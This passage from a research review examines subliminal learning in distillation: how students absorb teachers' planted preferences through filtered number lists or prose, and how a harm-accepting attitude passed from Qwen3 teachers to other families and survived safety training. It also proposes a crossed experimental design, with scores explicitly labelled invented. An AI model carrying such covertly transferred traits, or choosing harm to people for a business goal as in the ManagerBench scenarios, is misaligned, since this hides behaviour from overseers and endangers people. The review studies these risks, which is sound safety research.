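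Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training uses text in an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model that tools can detect. A student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers, which contain the quirk but not that style. If so, part of what the tools detect in directly trained models comes from the style of the training text rather than from the quirk.

The students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, yet the oracle was five times as successful with students of one kind of teacher as with students of another. Something in the teachers' text other than how often the quirk appeared affected the students' internals. This is the best sign in these studies that a student's activations can depend on which teacher wrote its data. Ability is an unlikely explanation, because quirks involving cakes and submarines don't make a model more capable.

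However, the experiment measures how easily a tool can read a quirk, not how much students resemble their teachers. Two models could both be hard to read for different reasons. No student had the same architecture as its teacher, so the results also can't show whether a shared architecture would make the trace stronger.

The result weakens the idea that a safety finding about one model carries over to related models. If the developer trains an unwanted habit into Heron and Plover learns it from Heron's answers, a tool that finds the habit in Heron could miss it in Plover.

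### Teachers weaker than their students

A weak teacher is another way to take ability out of the comparison. If a student starts to predict like a teacher that is worse than itself, it has not done so by becoming more capable. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers for pretraining, with four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Most of their experiments used a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens with the loss

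(1 − *α*) × (loss on the real next token) + *α* × (KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities).

With *α* = 0 the student trains without a teacher. The researchers used that run as the baseline and gave the distilled students the same random seed and the same text in the same order, so any difference between them and the baseline comes from the teacher.

They measured the results mainly in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The baseline student scored 12.2, and the weakest teacher 21.2. Learning from that teacher raised the student's perplexity by 2.9 per cent, even at the lowest weight tested for the teacher, *α* = 0.2. The student may have become more like the teacher, but perplexity measures how good its predictions are, not how closely they match the teacher's.

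A slightly better teacher of the same small size, with a perplexity of 16.3, made the student 1.2 per cent worse at predicting text but 1.3 per cent better on 15 benchmarks. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved the student on every type of test. That teacher had no extra ability to pass on, so distillation must do more than raise a student to its teacher's level. Stronger teachers weren't always more useful. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised benchmark accuracy by 4.3 per cent and the one with 8 billion by 2.8 per cent.

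The six studies differ in how far their baselines rule out ability as the cause.

| Study | What the distilled student is compared with | Could greater ability explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzillotta and colleagues | A student trained on labels, with the same architecture and data | Yes, because the baseline is much less accurate |
| Baek and Tegmark | The model before distillation | Yes, and the teacher is missing |
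| Yu and colleagues | The model before distillation, and the teacher | Yes, for the shifts in firing rates |
| Wang and colleagues | The model before distillation | Yes |
| Szablewski and colleagues | A model with the quirk trained in directly | Unlikely, but similarity to the teacher is not measured |
| Lu and Liu | A student with the same seed and data but no teacher | Not when the teacher is no better than the student |

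Lu and Liu's teachers also come in nearly matched pairs, which is the closest these studies get to having both a Kestrel and an Osprey. The 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens has a perplexity of 12.5, and the 8B teacher trained on 10 billion has 12.8. The small teacher improved the student's perplexity on other kinds of text by 4.4 per cent and the large one by 1.6 per cent, though the two should have had about the same effect if only a teacher's ability mattered. The match isn't perfect, because the small teacher itself had a lower perplexity on those texts, at 16.1 against 18.5. Comparing each student's activations with those of both teachers would show whether it had become more like its own teacher.

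## Distillation experiments that track unrelated traits

Researchers can rule out greater ability as the cause of a resemblance by giving the teacher a trait unrelated to ability, such as a favourite animal, and testing whether its students acquire it. Convergent learning would not explain this, because the structure of human language may lead every capable model to distinguish owls from otters, but not to prefer owls. If the student of an owl-preferring teacher names owls more often than an otherwise identical student of a neutral teacher, the preference came from the teacher's outputs.

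An inherited trait is therefore a marker of copying, like the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", except that the researchers introduce the trait themselves and know where it started.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues designed the standard experiment, which Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The teacher is a chat model with a system prompt such as "You love owls". The researchers give it a few numbers, for example 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and ask it to add up to ten more. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and ask it 50 questions about its favourite animal. The student often answers "owl", even though its fine-tuning data contained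 only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. It largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

Feng and colleagues measured the difference by fine-tuning two students on the same million lists, which Qwen2.5 7B wrote after being prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. Llama 3.1 8B did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The preference did transfer between the two companies' models, but very weakly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer across models than within one.

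Training settings can also prevent transfer. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how many independent directions the fine-tuning can change in each weight matrix. With 25,800 lists, a Qwen student restricted to one direction per matrix named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a student that could change all its weights did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, both acquired the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that when the student can't memorise individual lists, a small general change, such as a liking for cats, is the simplest way to fit the data. A developer who sees no transfer in a small trial could therefore still see it in a larger one.

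A student may also inherit a trait slightly different from the teacher's. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student more likely to name green, and this increase could be larger than the increase for emerald. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. A researcher who checks only for the exact trait could miss the inheritance.

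Zhao and Zhong also compared which groups of traits rise together in five models from four developers, always using a teacher and student from the same model. The median correlation between different models' patterns was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. Traits therefore seem to be related in roughly similar ways across these models, as convergent learning would predict, although a trait planted in one model barely transfers to another through numbers.

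### Why the numbers mean little to another model

An owl-preferring teacher and a cat-preferring teacher generate mostly the same lists. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of these preferences to divergence tokens, the few positions where the two teachers would predict different next tokens given the same preceding text. Leaving those positions out of the student's training largely stopped the transfer.

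The link between an animal and particular numbers could be meaningful, or it could be an accident of one model's weights. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The noise made transfer 1.9 times stronger in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas it should have weakened transfer if transfer depended on meaningful links.

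They conclude that the links between a teacher's preference and the numbers it produces are almost arbitrary, and that a student can recover the preference only if its weights contain the same links. This explains why transfer is so much stronger within one model. But the experiment doesn't rule out that some of the links are meaningful, and those could carry a weak signal to a model from another company.

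### Pythia and OLMo students

Models with the same base model share several things, including starting weights, training text and the order of that text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied these separately. Most of the experiments used 160-million-parameter Pythia models from the PolyPythias suite and one-billion-parameter OLMo models from DataDecide.

The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained students on the filtered lists. Control students learned from lists written by the untuned version of the teacher. The researchers measured the probability each student gave to the target animal on prompts about favourite animals. They trained thousands of students under many training settings.

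Most of the transfers between different models were small, so an average would have hidden them. The researchers instead counted exceedances, which are students of a biased teacher that give the target animal a higher probability than any control student does. For example, if five control students give "owl" probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 per cent, and five students of an owl-preferring teacher give 0.5, 2.5, 5, 9 and 14 per cent, the last two students are exceedances.

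Two exceedances among ten students are weak evidence, because randomly shuffling the labels "biased teacher" and "control" would produce at least two 22 per cent of the time. The researchers shuffled the labels 20,000 times for each condition. The chance level in the table is the number of exceedances that only 5 per cent of the shuffles went above. The gain is an exceedance's probability minus the probability for a control student trained with the same settings.

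| Teacher and student | Exceedances, share of runs | Exceedances, number | Chance level | Median gain among exceedances, points | Largest gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 5,806 | 258 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 5,730 | 383 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 957 | 264 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
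| Both different | 19% | 5,010 | 586 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 907 | 62 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 785 | 101 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 501 | 61 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 767 | 101 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Different size or design** | | | | | |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1,703 | 401 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
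| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 774 | 229 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every condition had far more exceedances than chance would produce. If shared starting weights were necessary for subliminal learning, no student without them would acquire the trait, so one reliable counterexample is enough to show that they aren't necessary, however small the effect. A gain of 0.8 points is enough if chance can't explain it, and chance would very rarely produce 5,010 exceedances where the usual upper limit is 586.

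When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 81 per cent of Pythia students failed to beat the best control, so shared weights may still matter. The 0.8 points is the median for the students that did beat it. The result is also consistent with the shared-initialisation theorem, which covers only students that start from their teacher's weights.

Small differences between the medians mean little, because an exceedance only has to beat the best control in its condition. Where all the controls score near zero, tiny gains count as exceedances and lower the median. This may be why the median is lower for two Pythia models than for a Pythia model and an OLMo model. The larger differences are more informative. In Pythia, sharing starting weights helped a lot even when the data order changed. In OLMo, models with the same starting weights and different corpora did no better than models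 that shared neither.

Some PolyPythias models were described in published work as differing from the original only in their starting weights. The researchers found that this was wrong and retrained two models themselves for one of the comparisons.

The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training on number lists, which made the students noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The OLMo students barely got worse at this.

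### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also tested on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text. The teachers had learned a preference for bears from invented documents. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of different sizes, Pythia with AMD's version of OLMo, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Teachers from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage.

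But in this experiment, the student was trained directly on the trait. Although the researchers removed bears from the text, the teacher still gave the word "bear" a raised probability, and the student learned to copy it. When they excluded 43 animal-name tokens from training, transfer within one model fell sharply but did not vanish, while transfer from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M almost disappeared. Most of the transfer between these two models therefore came from copying a preference that was visible in the teacher's probabilities. Rival companies seldom have access to a teacher's probabilities.

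The direction of distillation mattered too. Pythia 160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. In the experiments with number lists, some checkpoints from the middle of pretraining were good teachers but poor students. A failure to pass a trait from Heron to Plover is therefore only weak evidence about whether Plover could pass one to Heron.

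### A trait as a direction in the activations

The number experiments show that the student's answers change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* examined the student's activations, mainly in Qwen2.5 7B. The teacher's vector is the difference between its average activations with the animal prompt and with a neutral prompt. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in much the same way. The student's vector is the difference between its average activations after fine-tuning and before.

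As the student trained on number lists, its vector became more similar to the teacher's. For students of a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. The researchers also tested whether the vectors caused the transfer. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the lists, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they added the vector instead of using the system prompt, the lists still passed on the preference. Undoing the student's change along its vector after training removed more than half of the trait.

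A student can acquire a teacher's direction from text with no visible connection to it. These experiments are better evidence than the studies of distilled reasoning models that distillation transfers internal representations, because a liking for cats has nothing to do with ability. But the student started with the teacher's weights, so the two already used the same coordinates.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found a similar pattern in models that handle both text and images. They trained a student on number lists and used it to encode the prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, but the teacher's favourite colour and style did not carry over. A constant shift in the student accounted for much of the change in how it represented images.

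Some results don't fit a single vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared students of teachers biased by an added vector with students of teachers biased by a prompt. Only the students of the vector-biased teachers reproduced the vector, at the layer where the researchers had added it, though the other students acquired the preference at least as well. Some of the disagreement with the steering-vector study may come from how the vectors were defined. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while the vector in the steering-vector study came from the teacher's system prompt, and a student could match one and not the other.

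The steering-vector study also proposed that a trait transfers only if adding its vector makes the model express it. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to Qwen did not make it name the animal, and the preference did not pass to students. However, Feng and colleagues did transfer preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model, using a rank of one and a carefully chosen learning rate. The rule may describe which traits transfer easily rather than which can transfer at all.

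### The null result between Qwen and OLMo

The steering-vector account offers an explanation for why traits rarely cross between models. Adding an owl vector to a model has meaningful effects, such as more talk of owls, and meaningless side effects, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Filtering removes the meaningful effects from the training data but leaves the side effects. These depend on the model, so another model's owl vector would favour different numbers, and training that model on the first model's number lists would not push it towards its own owl vector.

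The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions from each model. Then they measured how well each model predicted text written under a given trait, with and without its own vector for that trait:

relative loss reduction = (*L*(unsteered) − *L*(steered)) / *L*(unsteered),

where *L* is the average loss per token. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the reduction is 5 per cent. A model's vector reliably helped it predict its own trait-influenced text. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and had no effect on its prediction of Qwen's ordinary text.

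This result need not contradict the Pythia and OLMo table, because the experiments measured different things. The steering-vector study added one fixed vector to the model and measured the loss. It did not train any OLMo student on Qwen's lists, and a trained student can change in many other ways. The study also averaged over ten traits, which would hide a small effect that appears in only a seventh of the runs. It compared chat models from different companies, whereas the Pythia and OLMo models were small base models that split text into tokens in similar ways.

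The test may also be too insensitive to detect a link between models, even one that is plain to a reader. The ordinary text was unfiltered, so a story that Qwen wrote under a prompt about happiness should be recognisably happy. One might expect a vector that makes OLMo happier to help it predict that story, but it did not.

The best supported conclusion is that shared weights are not necessary but make the transfer much stronger. The steering-vector account is consistent with this if several models share a few of the side effects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* offers a possible reason why they might. The researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used for the first number in each list. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer within Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent within OLMo models. If two models learned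 from similar text that certain numbers go with certain animals, a change in frequencies might be linked to the same animal in both. The student would then be copying the teacher through a link that each had learned for itself. Testing this would require training students on random lists drawn at the frequencies of another model's teacher.

Subliminal learning also occurred without low-rank training or an adaptive optimiser in the Pythia experiments and in work by Feng and colleagues, although the steering-vector study had treated both conditions as necessary.

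### Hidden preferences in ordinary prose

Most distillation between companies uses prose or code, which can transmit more of a teacher's traits than numbers can. Andrew Draganov and colleagues gave teachers a preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, had them answer ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and filtered out any answer that seemed to show the preference. Students from other model families still acquired the preferences when trained on the remaining answers.

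Later work suggests that the filter missed indirect references to Catholicism. Feng and colleagues found words that hint at the religion, such as "grace" and "reverence", in about one in 200 of the filtered answers. A different model, given the same filtering instructions, rejected about half of a sample of the answers with these words and 2 per cent of the others. With fine-tuning restricted to rank one, students trained on the data this model had filtered named Catholicism about half as often as those trained on the original filtered data. At least part of the transfer therefore depended on meaning that a careful reader could notice and any model trained on human text could pick up.

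### Teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

Anyone who distils a rival's model to improve their own mostly collects correct answers to technical questions. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a model trained on such answers can also pick up an attitude to human harm. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on 22 short scenarios, using continuations that accepted harm for one version and avoided it for the other. The two were almost equally capable, scoring 74.0 and 74.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

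Both teachers and the original model answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only questions that all three got right at least once, and used one correct answer from each. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral's Ministral 8B, and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B on each teacher's answers.

The students then took ManagerBench, a test in which a model acting as a manager must choose between its business objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Qwen2.5 students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 31.0 per cent for students of the harm-accepting teacher, a gap of 27.7 points. The gap for Granite students was 23.5 points. Students of the unmodified teacher scored in between.

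This design has the matched control that most distillation studies lack. The two teachers have the same architecture, answered the same questions and are equally capable, so any difference between their students must come from the change in attitude and its effect on the teachers' wording. Convergent learning would not explain such a difference. The Granite gap is better evidence of transfer between developers than the Qwen2.5 gap, because Qwen2.5 comes from the same company as the teachers.

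### Masking about 2 per cent of the answers

To find what carried the attitude, Tang and Yen located the divergence tokens between their two teachers, which occurred at about 2 per cent of the positions in the answers. Many were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. The same word could be a divergence token in one sentence and not in another.

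They then trained new students with those positions left out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of other positions, chosen at random.

| Student | Positions left out | Harm avoided, student of harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, student of harm-accepting teacher | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
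| | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Compared with random masking, masking the divergence tokens removed 64 per cent of Granite's gap and 28 per cent of Qwen's, without significantly changing accuracy on new questions. Much of the attitude therefore came from a small number of word choices, but the remaining gaps were still statistically significant. Masking worked better in the number experiments, perhaps because prose can express the same tendency in more ways. Finding the divergence tokens requires a second teacher with a different attitude, which a company training on a rival's answers wouldn't have.

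The attitude was also hard to remove. Tang and Yen gave some students general safety training on preference data, which made all of them avoid harm more often. Even so, Qwen students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 52.1 per cent for students of the unmodified teacher. For Granite students, the corresponding figures were 65.5 and 72.5 per cent. If Heron and Plover had both learned from Kestrel, their developers' safety training might not erase what they had in common.

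### A weaker teacher and no change in refusals

When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral Small 3.2 24B, the effect was weaker and less consistent. Ministral 8B students kept the expected order, with smaller gaps. Qwen2.5 students of the two modified teachers differed in the expected direction, but students of the unmodified teacher did not fall reliably between them. The Granite students hardly differed.

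The teachers' own attitudes don't explain this, since the two Mistral teachers differed by 27 points on ManagerBench and the two Qwen teachers by 31. With only two teacher families and three students, the experiment can't show whether related models transfer traits better or whether the results reflect peculiarities of particular pairs. The only student that kept the full order came from the teacher's own developer, but Granite learned readily from the Qwen teacher without any known relation to it.

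The teacher's attitude to harm had no consistent effect on the students' compliance with harmful requests, as measured by HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This is weak evidence about whether refusal behaviour transfers between models, because the teachers barely differed on these tests. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5 per cent of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0 per cent. The result does show that a model's attitude to harm in business decisions can change without changing its refusals, so a shared attitude in Heron and Plover would not imply a shared refusal direction.

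Testing refusal properly would require two teachers that refuse different borderline requests but answer science questions equally well.

### Several teachers at once

Real models usually learn from more than one teacher, and the second may be a model that only edits the data. Tang and Yen had a different model paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers before training. The gap between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers persisted in every combination, but the paraphraser also affected the students' behavior. Qwen2.5 students trained on the unmodified teacher's answers avoided harm 14.5 points less often than an untrained copy when Ministral had paraphrased the answers, and 18.6 points more often when Granite had. This 33-point difference between paraphrasers was larger than the difference between the two opposed teachers in the original experiment. A company that uses one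 model to edit another's answers may therefore pass on traits from both to the model it trains.

A model can pass on a preference without writing any of the text. Feng and colleagues describe a method that scores pairs of answers in an existing preference dataset by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" shifts a model towards the preferred answer:

score = [log *p*(preferred | owl prompt) − log *p*(rejected | owl prompt)] − [log *p*(preferred) − log *p*(rejected)].

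If the preferred answer leads by 3 with the prompt and by 1 without it, the score is 2. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made students write stories about owls, though hardly any of the prompts mentioned them. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, who devised the method, found that it could also pass preferences between model families. Many developers use a strong model to filter or label their data, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. These results don't establish whether ordinary filtering, with no planted preference, leaves a detectable trace of the model that did it.

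Mixing data from several sources should weaken the trace of each one. When Feng and colleagues replaced part of a Reagan-preferring teacher's answers with neutral ones, students named Reagan less often. With the smaller shares of teacher answers, they named him no more often than an untrained model did. Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's made students avoid harm more often, without a significant loss of accuracy.

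Schaffelder and Gatt (2026), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied the effect of mixing text from different companies' models. They fine-tuned two Llama models on text from sources that included Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon models in the smallest size group, and GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek in the largest. Using several sources helped keep the fine-tuned models' outputs varied. Fine-tuning also reduced models' bias towards their own writing. Human text reduced it most, followed by text from several models.

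One would expect varied outputs if no single teacher dominated, but the study did not plant a trait in any source, so it can't show how much each teacher passed on. Students may also inherit variety itself. *On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models* reports that a model's tendency towards varied or repetitive answers passed partly to its students through unrelated lists of numbers.

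If dilution works as these experiments suggest, two models that each learned from many teachers could share a source whose traits are too faint to detect in them. Finding a shared arbitrary trait would still be evidence of copying, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence against a common source.

### What crosses between families

An arbitrary preference, such as a liking for cats, barely transfers between model families through filtered numbers. It transfers more readily through prose that contains faint hints of it, and through on-policy distillation, where the student has access to the teacher's probability for the animal's name. An attitude to harm transferred from Qwen3 to Granite through science answers with a gap of 23.5 points, whereas Qwen's liking for cats transferred to Llama by only a few per cent. The figures measure different traits on different tests, so their ratio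 means little, but they suggest that ordinary prose transfers traits between companies' models better than numbers do.

Skills can also pass from teacher to student, at least when both start from the same model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary Alpaca instructions, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A control student trained on answers from a teacher without the letter-counting training did not improve. A skill like this is weaker evidence of copying than a favourite animal, since a developer could teach it directly.

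All the transfers between model families are changes in outputs. The evidence that a student's activations turn towards its teacher's vector comes from students that began with the teacher's weights. Granite's answers moved towards the attitude of its Qwen teacher, but the experiment did not measure whether the two models' representations of harm became more similar. Granite may have changed how it used a distinction it already had, much as the distilled students in Yu and colleagues' experiments changed how often they used their existing features.

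## Designing an experiment that separates the two explanations

An experiment that varied the teacher, the corpus and the seed, then compared the students' activations, could estimate how much of the resemblance between two chat models comes from a shared teacher, how much from shared web text, and how much would exist without either. No study described so far does this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* comes closest, but it measured a planted preference in the students' answers, not the similarity of their activations.

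### Eight models and 28 pairs

The smallest complete version needs two pretraining corpora (A and B), two teachers (Kestrel and Osprey) and two training runs for each combination, which makes eight chat models. All eight have the same architecture and tokenizer, train on the same amount of text, and learn from their teacher's answers to the same post-training prompts. The researchers then run the same test texts through every model and compute a similarity score for each of the 28 pairs. The scores in this table are invented.

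| What the two models share | What differs | Pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus and teacher | Seed only | 4 | 0.90 |
| Corpus | Teacher | 8 | 0.80 |
| Teacher | Corpus | 8 | 0.70 |
| Neither | Corpus and teacher | 8 | 0.62 |
| Architecture only (untrained copies) | Seed | 28 | 0.40 |

The seed varies in every row, and each run should start from its own random weights. If the researchers reused the same two seeds for every row, half the pairs in the second, third and fourth rows would start from identical weights, but no pairs in the first row would. Preferences passed much more easily between Pythia models that shared starting weights, so shared weights might also make activations more alike and distort the comparison between rows.

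The weights are worth checking after the first training step as well as at initialization, to confirm that the seeds had the intended effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that some mislabelled PolyPythias models had different weights from the original model at step 0 but identical weights at step 1, apparently because something had reset them. All eight runs should also use the same code and hardware. When the researchers retrained the original model with its own seed on a newer version of the training code, the learning rate fell on a different schedule, and the new model acquired preferences from its teachers less readily than the others.

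The choice of corpus B depends on which accidental features of the training data the researchers want to rule out. Mukherjee and colleagues found that switching to separate English documents from the same source made no consistent difference, while adding another language did. If B is a second sample from the crawl that supplied A, the experiment tests only for accidental features of individual documents. Drawing B from a different kind of source, such as books and newspapers instead of web pages, would be a more demanding test.

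Both corpora also have to cover the concepts in the test. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained small models on five corpora, with five seeds each and a random-weight baseline, and compared their activations with human brain activity. It also checked what share of the test words appeared in each corpus and how often they appeared. Without such a check, a low similarity score between models trained on different corpora might only mean that one corpus hardly mentions a tested concept, such as household chemicals.

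The teacher models, Kestrel and Osprey, should be trained on a third corpus. If Kestrel were trained on corpus A, its students trained on A could resemble it because of both distillation and shared training data, while its students trained on corpus B could resemble it only because of distillation.

### Reading the scores

Changing the teacher lowers the mean similarity score from 0.90 to 0.80 among models with the same corpus and from 0.70 to 0.62 among models with different corpora, an average effect of 0.09. Changing the corpus lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70 among models with the same teacher and from 0.80 to 0.62 among models with different teachers, an average effect of 0.19. Both effects are inheritance, because similarity falls when the source changes.

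Two models that share no training data and are not linked by distillation still have a similarity score of 0.62, which is 0.22 above the untrained copies. This remaining similarity is the part most likely to come from convergent learning. Training may replace some of the initial similarity due to architecture, so the learned part could be anywhere between 0.22 and 0.62.

The remainder is also an upper limit on convergence, because it includes the effects of everything all eight models share. They share the architecture, the tokenizer, the language, the post-training prompts and any ancestor common to Kestrel and Osprey.

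Other results would be easier to interpret. If all four means were between 0.87 and 0.90, lineage would hardly matter. If changing the teacher lowered the score to 0.60 but changing the corpus lowered it only to 0.88, most of the similarity would come from the teacher.

*Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of an early language in speech models that later learned another, suggests a way to put such scores on a common scale. It uses the score between two models with entirely separate training data as the expected lower limit, and the score between separate models trained on the same language as the expected upper limit. In the invented example, these limits are 0.62 and 0.90. A shared corpus moves the score 64 per cent of the way from the lower limit to the upper, since (0.80 − 0.62) / (0.90 − 0.62) = 0.64, and a shared teacher moves it 29 per cent of the way.

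Averaging the two teacher effects could be misleading, because the effects of teacher and corpus may multiply instead of adding. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* distilled between 13 checkpoints of the same model in every combination. Multiplying a number for each teacher by a number for each student, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were in training, accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in how strongly a preference transferred. If activations follow the same pattern, a corpus that makes students more receptive will also increase the teacher effect, so researchers should report that effect separately for each corpus.

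### Excess similarity to the teacher

The table compares students with one another. A more direct measure compares each student with its teacher:

excess(*S*) = sim(*S*, *T*) − sim(*S*, *C*)

where *T* is the model that taught student *S*, and *C* is an equally capable model that did not.

The comparison model has to match the teacher in capability because distillation usually makes the student better. Suppose the student, Plover, has a similarity score of 0.60 with both its teacher, Kestrel, and a weaker model before distillation, and afterwards scores 0.70 with Kestrel and 0.62 with the weaker model. Measured against the weaker model, Plover's excess similarity to Kestrel has grown from zero to 0.08. But if Plover's score with Osprey, which is as capable as Kestrel, also rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the excess measured against Osprey is still zero, and Plover has only become more like strong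 models in general.

Nikolić and colleagues also use control models in their test for descent, choosing controls with the same domain and purpose as the suspected parent. They point out that no fixed level of agreement shows that one model descends from another. Using several controls is safer than using one, since a single control may be unusual.

Rawat and colleagues' method picked the right teacher for all 19 students when it had an earlier version of each student as a reference. Without the reference, it was right for only two of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B and none of the 12 students of Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B.

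Even a well-matched control can be easier or harder to resemble than the teacher. The crossed design solves this problem by using each teacher, Kestrel and Osprey, as the control for the other's students. These scores are also invented.

| Student's teacher | Similarity to Kestrel | Similarity to Osprey | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Osprey | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.01 |

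Kestrel resembles all the students more than Osprey does, which raises the first excess and lowers the second by the same amount. Averaging the two cancels this difference and gives 0.015. A researcher who trained only Kestrel's students would have reported 0.04, more than twice the teacher's real effect.

The researchers should keep every student in this calculation. Rawat and colleagues dropped five of their 24 students because distillation had not improved them. That is reasonable for testing a detector, but here it would leave the groups unequal and discard students that copied their teachers without improving.

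### Students that separate policy, style and source

In the crossed design, every student learns from some model, and changing the teacher changes the refusal policy, the writing style and any other traits of the teacher's text all at once. Five additions would help to separate these effects. The first four need only more post-training, which takes much less compute than pretraining.

The first comparison group consists of students trained on answers people wrote to the same prompts. If Kestrel's and Osprey's students resemble each other more than they resemble the human-taught students, the two teachers probably share something that human text lacks, such as traits from a shared ancestor. The writers would have to work without chatbots, because otherwise the human-taught students would also be learning from a model.

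The second addition is to have different teachers teach the same policy. The researchers write two policies for borderline requests, such as questions about locks, and have both Kestrel and Osprey answer such requests under each policy. Comparing students taught the same policy by different teachers with students taught different policies by the same teacher separates the effect of the policy from the effect of everything else in the teacher's text.

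Teachers that behave alike can affect their students differently. In the bear experiments of *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, moving the statements about people's fondness for bears from the end of each teacher document to the start left the teachers about as biased, but their students acquired much less of the preference. Kestrel and Osprey could therefore refuse the same requests and still differ in how strongly they pass refusal on to their students, so the researchers should also check which requests the students refuse.

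The third is a group whose teacher writes only unrelated content. Kestrel answers questions about mathematics, code and cooking, and the researchers remove anything about harm or refusal. If the harm directions of Kestrel's students still differ systematically from those of Osprey's students, something other than explicit refusals must cause the difference.

Keeping the content unrelated is difficult. In the bear experiments, the researchers discarded any passage in which a student mentioned bears or other animals. This removed about a quarter of the text from students of biased teachers and about 4 per cent of the text from control students. A larger model then classified 0.29 per cent of the remaining passages as still referring to the target animal, compared with 0.09 per cent for the controls.

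Those controls had a placebo teacher, which was the same base model fine-tuned on documents of similar length and style that contained a neutral detail, such as a lighthouse, in place of the bears. From 60,000 generated documents, the researchers kept about 8,000 that met their criteria. In a study of refusal, the placebo version of Kestrel could learn an equally detailed policy on a harmless topic, such as date formatting.

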